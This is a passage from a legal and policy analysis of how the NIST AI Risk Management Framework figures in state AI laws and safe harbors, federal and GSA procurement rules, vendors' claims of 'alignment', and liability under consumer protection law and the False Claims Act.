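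| Civil penalty | Under the consumer protection act | Up to $20,000 per violation | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continued violation |

### Other state laws and bills

California and New York regulate developers of the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models, but neither state's law names the AI RMF. As Fryc explains, California requires developers to disclose whether and how far they use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act similarly requires them to describe how they handle such standards. Developers could presumably cite the AI RMF in these disclosures, but they could also cite something else. In Illinois, the 2026 frontier bills SB 3312 and HB 4799 go further and require developers to implement a framework based on such standards.

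States have also regulated their own use of AI. Texas's SB 1964, passed in 2025, requires the state's information technology department to write an AI code of ethics for state agencies and local governments. The code's guidance must align with AI RMF 1.0. Like the federal OMB memoranda, the law binds government bodies rather than the companies that sell to them.

Several 2026 bills would give the AI RMF more weight than any of the laws above. Washington's HB 2157 would presume that a company complies with the law if it follows the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. New York's S 1169 would require a risk policy that conforms to the AI RMF or another standard chosen by the state's attorney general, a much stricter duty than having to consider the framework. Both were still proposals when Fryc surveyed them, so they don't show what companies must do.

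Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies against product liability lawsuits, so an injured person could lose a case because of the company's risk program. Fryc groups these bills with Texas, but they would go further, because the Texas protection applies only when the attorney general sues. To qualify under the bills, developers would have to test their systems and give the state attorney general a data sheet on training data, foreseeable risks and red-team results. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

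### Whether safe harbors reward the right thing

The best argument for a safe harbor is that a law that punishes companies for the problems they discover discourages them from looking. A retailer that never compares older and younger applicants, for example, has no damaging figures for anyone to find. Colorado's old defense and the Texas protection both reward companies for finding problems, which should make an honest review less risky. Fryc adds that documented governance gives regulators a reason to extend good faith.

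One objection to safe harbors is that following a good process does not show that the outcome is fair, since the AI RMF has no pass mark. A company can document its process well and still reject a job applicant unfairly. Safe harbors may also favor large companies, which can afford consultants and auditors.

This objection seems decisive against a rule that protects companies merely for following a framework, as Washington's bill nearly does. It is weaker against Colorado's old defense, which required the company to cure the violation. Texas is in between because section 552.105(e) does not require a cure, but the 60-day notice period gives a company a strong reason to make one.

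Colorado's new law avoids the problem by giving companies no credit for process, but it also removed the duty to look for discrimination. The retailer could use its tool for years without comparing results across age groups, at least until someone sued under another law. Individuals cannot sue under SB 26-189. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, criticizes this gap and the law's many exemptions in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. A better law would keep the duty to test for discrimination and would protect only companies that repair what they find, including for the people already affected.

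### The problem with "latest version"

Colorado's old law and Montana's statute both refer to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, and Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile. This wording saves legislators from amending the law whenever NIST updates a document. It also lets NIST, a federal agency, change the effect of a state law without a vote in that state.

The risk is more than theoretical, since NIST is already revising the AI RMF on White House instructions. If the new version no longer covered harmful bias, a company could follow it without ever comparing applicants by age. Colorado's old defense did not guard against this. It accepted other frameworks only if they were about as strict as the state's own requirements, but it accepted the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 together without that test.

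A company that follows version 1.0 could be out of date as soon as NIST publishes a new version. None of the three laws sets a transition period or specifies whether the relevant version is the one current when the company acted or when the state sued, though the word "substantially" gives Texas companies some leeway. Adopting new versions automatically also raises a constitutional question, because some state courts have rejected laws that adopt future versions of outside documents, on the ground that legislators cannot give their lawmaking power to someone else.

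Texas avoided these problems for its own agencies by naming a fixed version. A legislature could keep such a law current by letting a state official adopt later versions after public comment. Colorado's old law already had much of this mechanism, since it let the attorney general designate frameworks and write rules for the defense.

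## Federal purchasing and companies' claims of alignment

A federal agency can require a company to follow the AI RMF by writing it into a contract, and OMB uses its procurement memoranda to tell agencies which terms to include.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a federal agency wants to buy the tool that scores job applications. OMB's current rules are in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which sets out what agencies must do at each stage of a purchase. It covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and contracts renewed since then.

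The agency first brings together officials from fields such as procurement, technology, privacy and civil rights. They list the risks and judge whether the likely uses are high-impact, as hiring probably is. The AI RMF's map function would suit this task, but OMB directs the team to nine principles from a 2020 executive order instead.

Next, the agency writes the solicitation. It must tell bidders what documentation it will need and, where practicable, that the use is high-impact. An agency that wanted to use the AI RMF could also ask each bidder for a written account of how it follows the framework. If the account were a condition of award, the agency would have to reject a bidder that sent none. If it were a scoring factor, that bidder would lose points but could still win with a better or cheaper tool. Either way, the agency would have to specify what counts as proof, because NIST issues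 no certificate.

Before choosing a winner, the agency must test the proposed tools as far as practicable. The contract must then let it keep testing, for example every quarter. When the agency runs these tests itself, it must use data it has defined, and the vendor should not have access to that data. The agency could run a set of old applications through the tool, compare the scores of men and women, and repeat the comparison after each update. The AI RMF describes this kind of work under its Measure function. The results would be better evidence than a bidder's statement, because the vendor could not tune the tool to the test. OMB also lets agencies leave the testing to the vendor where that is most appropriate, but they must then monitor it closely.

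The AI RMF could help at most of these stages, but only if the agency chooses to use it. M-25-22 does not mention the framework or NIST.

### What M-24-18 contained

M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, which OMB's previous director signed on September 24, 2024. Young (2024), in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, referred to the AI RMF or the Generative AI Profile in these places:

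| Place | Reference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4, introduction | "More specific advice and best practices" are in the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Suggested reading |
| Note 24 | Agencies "may find it helpful to refer to" sources such as the Profile | Suggested reading |
| Note 27 | AI systems "may require more frequent maintenance", from Appendix B of the AI RMF | Supports advice on budgets |
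| Notes 40 to 42 | Nine risk categories are "a subset of those identified in" the Profile, which also supplies explanations of two | OMB encouraged agencies to have vendors' test documents cover the nine |
| Section 6 | Definitions of "confabulations" and "hyperparameters" | Vocabulary |

When an agency bought a general-purpose generative AI system for use across several of its offices, the contract had to require the vendor to document its testing and red teaming. OMB encouraged agencies to have those documents cover the nine risk categories, which included confabulation and privacy. If an agency required this, a vendor that submitted nothing on confabulation would have broken the contract, even if the contract never named NIST.

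M-24-18's testing rules for general-purpose systems covered solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, and OMB rescinded the whole memorandum eleven days later, on April 3. The memorandum's stricter rules for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had applied since December 2024.

M-24-18 made more concrete use of NIST in its guidance on buying face recognition systems. It told agencies to address in their contracts, where practicable, a requirement that vendors submit the systems to NIST's own evaluations. Unlike the AI RMF, those evaluations produce error rates that an agency can compare across vendors.

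The White House (2025) explained the change in procurement policy in general terms, quoting Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's slow adoption of AI. Vought kept the agency's right to test but dropped the specific provisions on vendors' test results for demographic groups and on reporting serious AI incidents, normally within 72 hours. Under M-24-18, contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI could not stop an agency from disclosing its test results, but M-25-22 protects only disclosure inside the government, so a rejected applicant is less likely to see the results.

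In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 to carry out President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI". OMB told agencies to require large language models to meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to ask vendors for documents such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits. These principles concern what a model tells its users, so a company could follow the AI RMF closely and still sell a model that an agency considers politically slanted.

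### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many other agencies buy, so its standard terms apply to much of the federal market. During 2026 it wrote an AI clause, 552.239-7001, and changed the AI RMF's role in the clause while drafting it.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to supply documents on request, including "system documentation consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines", such as system cards. The duty began after the contract was awarded, so it was neither a condition of award nor a scoring factor. GSA asked for "existing commercial documentation", which suggests that a contractor could send what it already had. The AI RMF prescribes no format for a system card, so it would have been hard to show that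 a card was inconsistent with it.

The same item called for documentation consistent with the Unbiased AI Principles. In its version of those principles, GSA described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, while version 1.0 of the AI RMF has a category on those subjects. The two do not strictly conflict, because the principles were about a model's answers and the category mainly concerns an organization's workforce and procedures. Still, a careful contractor might have hesitated to hand over its notes on that category.

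In June, GSA published a revised draft that covered only large language models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the draft had to define which companies in the supply chain owed which duties, and that it borrowed the definitions from Appendix A of AI RMF 1.0. Appendix A describes the people who work on an AI system at each stage. A company could therefore have owed contractual duties because of how NIST's document classified its work, without having to follow any of the framework's advice on risk.

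GSA removed those role definitions from the final text, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* of October 13, 2026. The clause now passes down to subcontractors that handle government data and perform "AI design, AI development, AI deployment, or operation and monitoring tasks". It still uses some of the framework's vocabulary, since those are also the names of four groups of tasks in the framework's Appendix A.

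GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its published regulations for a whole group of contracts. GSA (2026) had already instructed its acquisition staff to follow the text of such deviations instead of the regulations. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalog of contracts on November 6. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The clause stays in place until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which GSA had set no dates when it issued the clause. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the rulemaking as a future step.

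The final clause relies more on testing and notice requirements than on frameworks. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It must notify the government within seven days of a material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers more biased or less truthful. The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor whose model does badly on those tests gains little by showing that it followed the AI RMF.

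### What companies mean by "aligned"

Companies that sell to federal agencies or other customers often say they are "aligned" with the AI RMF. The term has no official definition, and the claim's value depends on what the company provides to support it.

The weakest claim of alignment is a company's own description with no outside check. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of 2024, for example, arranges its account of how the company builds generative AI under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The report shows which practices Microsoft considers important and how it groups them. But Microsoft chose the examples, and almost any set of practices could fit under four such broad headings.

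A published mapping is more useful because a buyer can find specific errors in it. Saxton's list, described earlier, is an example, although it is not a large vendor's claim about its products. It marks some matches as only partial, so a buyer knows where to ask questions. A mapping shows that a company has a written control for an item, but to find out whether staff use it, the buyer would need records from a particular system, such as the test results for the hiring tool.

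In a third-party attestation, an outside assessor gives an opinion on a company's claim. Workday, a human-resources software company, announced in 2025 that the assessor Coalfire had attested to its alignment with the AI RMF. Coalfire's involvement makes it harder for Workday to exaggerate, but the two companies must still agree on what to examine and how much evidence is enough. Announcements rarely include the products and dates the assessor covered, so a buyer should ask for the full report.

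Some companies offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer using any other Amazon service could not rely on that certificate. This is the best-defined of the four claims because the company being certified did not write the requirements. However, the certificate would satisfy a contract that specifically asks for AI RMF alignment only if the contract accepted it as a substitute.

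Workday also obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025. In May of that year, a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to pursue an age discrimination claim over Workday's screening tools as a nationwide collective action. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate. Deciding that requires evidence of what happened to the applicants, which a review of the company's governance cannot provide.

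### Whether practice matches the promise

The closest evidence on how far such claims match practice comes from a study of other promises, the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These covered matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) grades each company on its public disclosures, using a detailed scoring scheme based on eight commitments.

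The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 received zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they do not prove that the companies broke their promises. A company might guard its model weights well but publish nothing about it, partly for security reasons. The study is better evidence that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise. Claims about the AI RMF are probably at least as hard to check, since the framework lets each organization decide which practices suit it.

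### Liability for following the framework, or claiming to

Even without the statutory defenses that some states have adopted, a court could consider the AI RMF as evidence of reasonable care. Fryc writes that courts already use similar frameworks this way, but cites no ruling that applies the AI RMF. The two older negligence cases mentioned earlier concerned a school playground injury and a claim against a cruise line.

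Either side could use the framework. The vendor of the hiring tool could present its test records to show that it was careful. A rejected applicant could cite the framework to show that the vendor skipped a test that other companies run. It would be awkward for a vendor that had advertised its alignment to argue that the framework was irrelevant.

Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning. Most states still let courts consider industry standards on those questions, according to Fryc, but a minority do not. Courts have also not settled whether AI software is a product.

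Following a standard can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, but it may not help if the company knew about a remaining danger. Fryc cites a 2008 Tennessee case in which DaimlerChrysler had met industry standards but had neither fixed a known risk nor warned about it. This is a concern for a company that takes the AI RMF seriously, because the framework's measure function creates a record of what the company knew.

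The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also bring a case against a company that deceives consumers by falsely claiming alignment, even if the company made the claim voluntarily. It has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a program for transferring personal data from Europe, or in its predecessor. Those cases were fairly easy to prove because the Commerce Department kept a list of participants. Nobody keeps such a list for the AI RMF, so the FTC would need to show that a specific statement was untrue, such as a claim that an outside firm had tested every product.

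Government contractors face a harsher law, the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The statement must also be material, meaning it mattered to the government's decision to pay.

A cybersecurity case shows how this can work with a NIST document. MORSECORP, a defense contractor, had to report how fully it had implemented NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of security controls. It reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told the company that its actual score was minus 142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

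MORSECORP's contracts required the controls, and the scoring method made the error easy to see. The government would usually lack both advantages with the AI RMF. A vendor that writes only that its hiring tool is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" has said very little that anyone could prove false. The vendor's risk rises if the agency makes alignment a condition of award and asks for specifics, such as test results. Specifics make the claim more useful to the agency, and a vendor that invents them has lied about facts the agency asked for.

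### The case for self-attestation

Self-attestation is cheap. A ten-person company can spend a few days writing down how it tests its product, but it may not be able to afford an outside assessment. A large competitor can spread that cost over many contracts. If every agency required an outside assessor's attestation, some small firms would stop bidding. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for contractors, raised a related concern about GSA's June draft, asking GSA to phase in the clause and reduce its compliance burdens (PSC 2026).

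GSA's final clause partly allows this approach. A main contractor must show that it complies, and its evidence can include attestations from its subcontractors. It must also document its own checks on those subcontractors and remains responsible for carrying out the clause, so it has reason to question their statements before passing them on.

The main criticism is that a buyer cannot verify the statement. A careless company can make the same statement as a careful one and save money by skipping the work. The threat of a lawsuit deters outright lies but does little to deter vague claims.

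This objection is strongest for high-impact uses such as hiring, where the people at risk did not choose the tool and cannot inspect it. The agency's own tests are a better answer than requiring every vendor to hire an assessor, who would also lack a pass mark. The tests require little from a small vendor beyond access and time, and they measure what the tool does. An agency could accept a vendor's own statement about its process if the statement names the version of the AI RMF, the product and the date. The agency could then run the test on men's and women's applications itself. For a tool that only sorts meeting notes, the statement alone would probably be enough.
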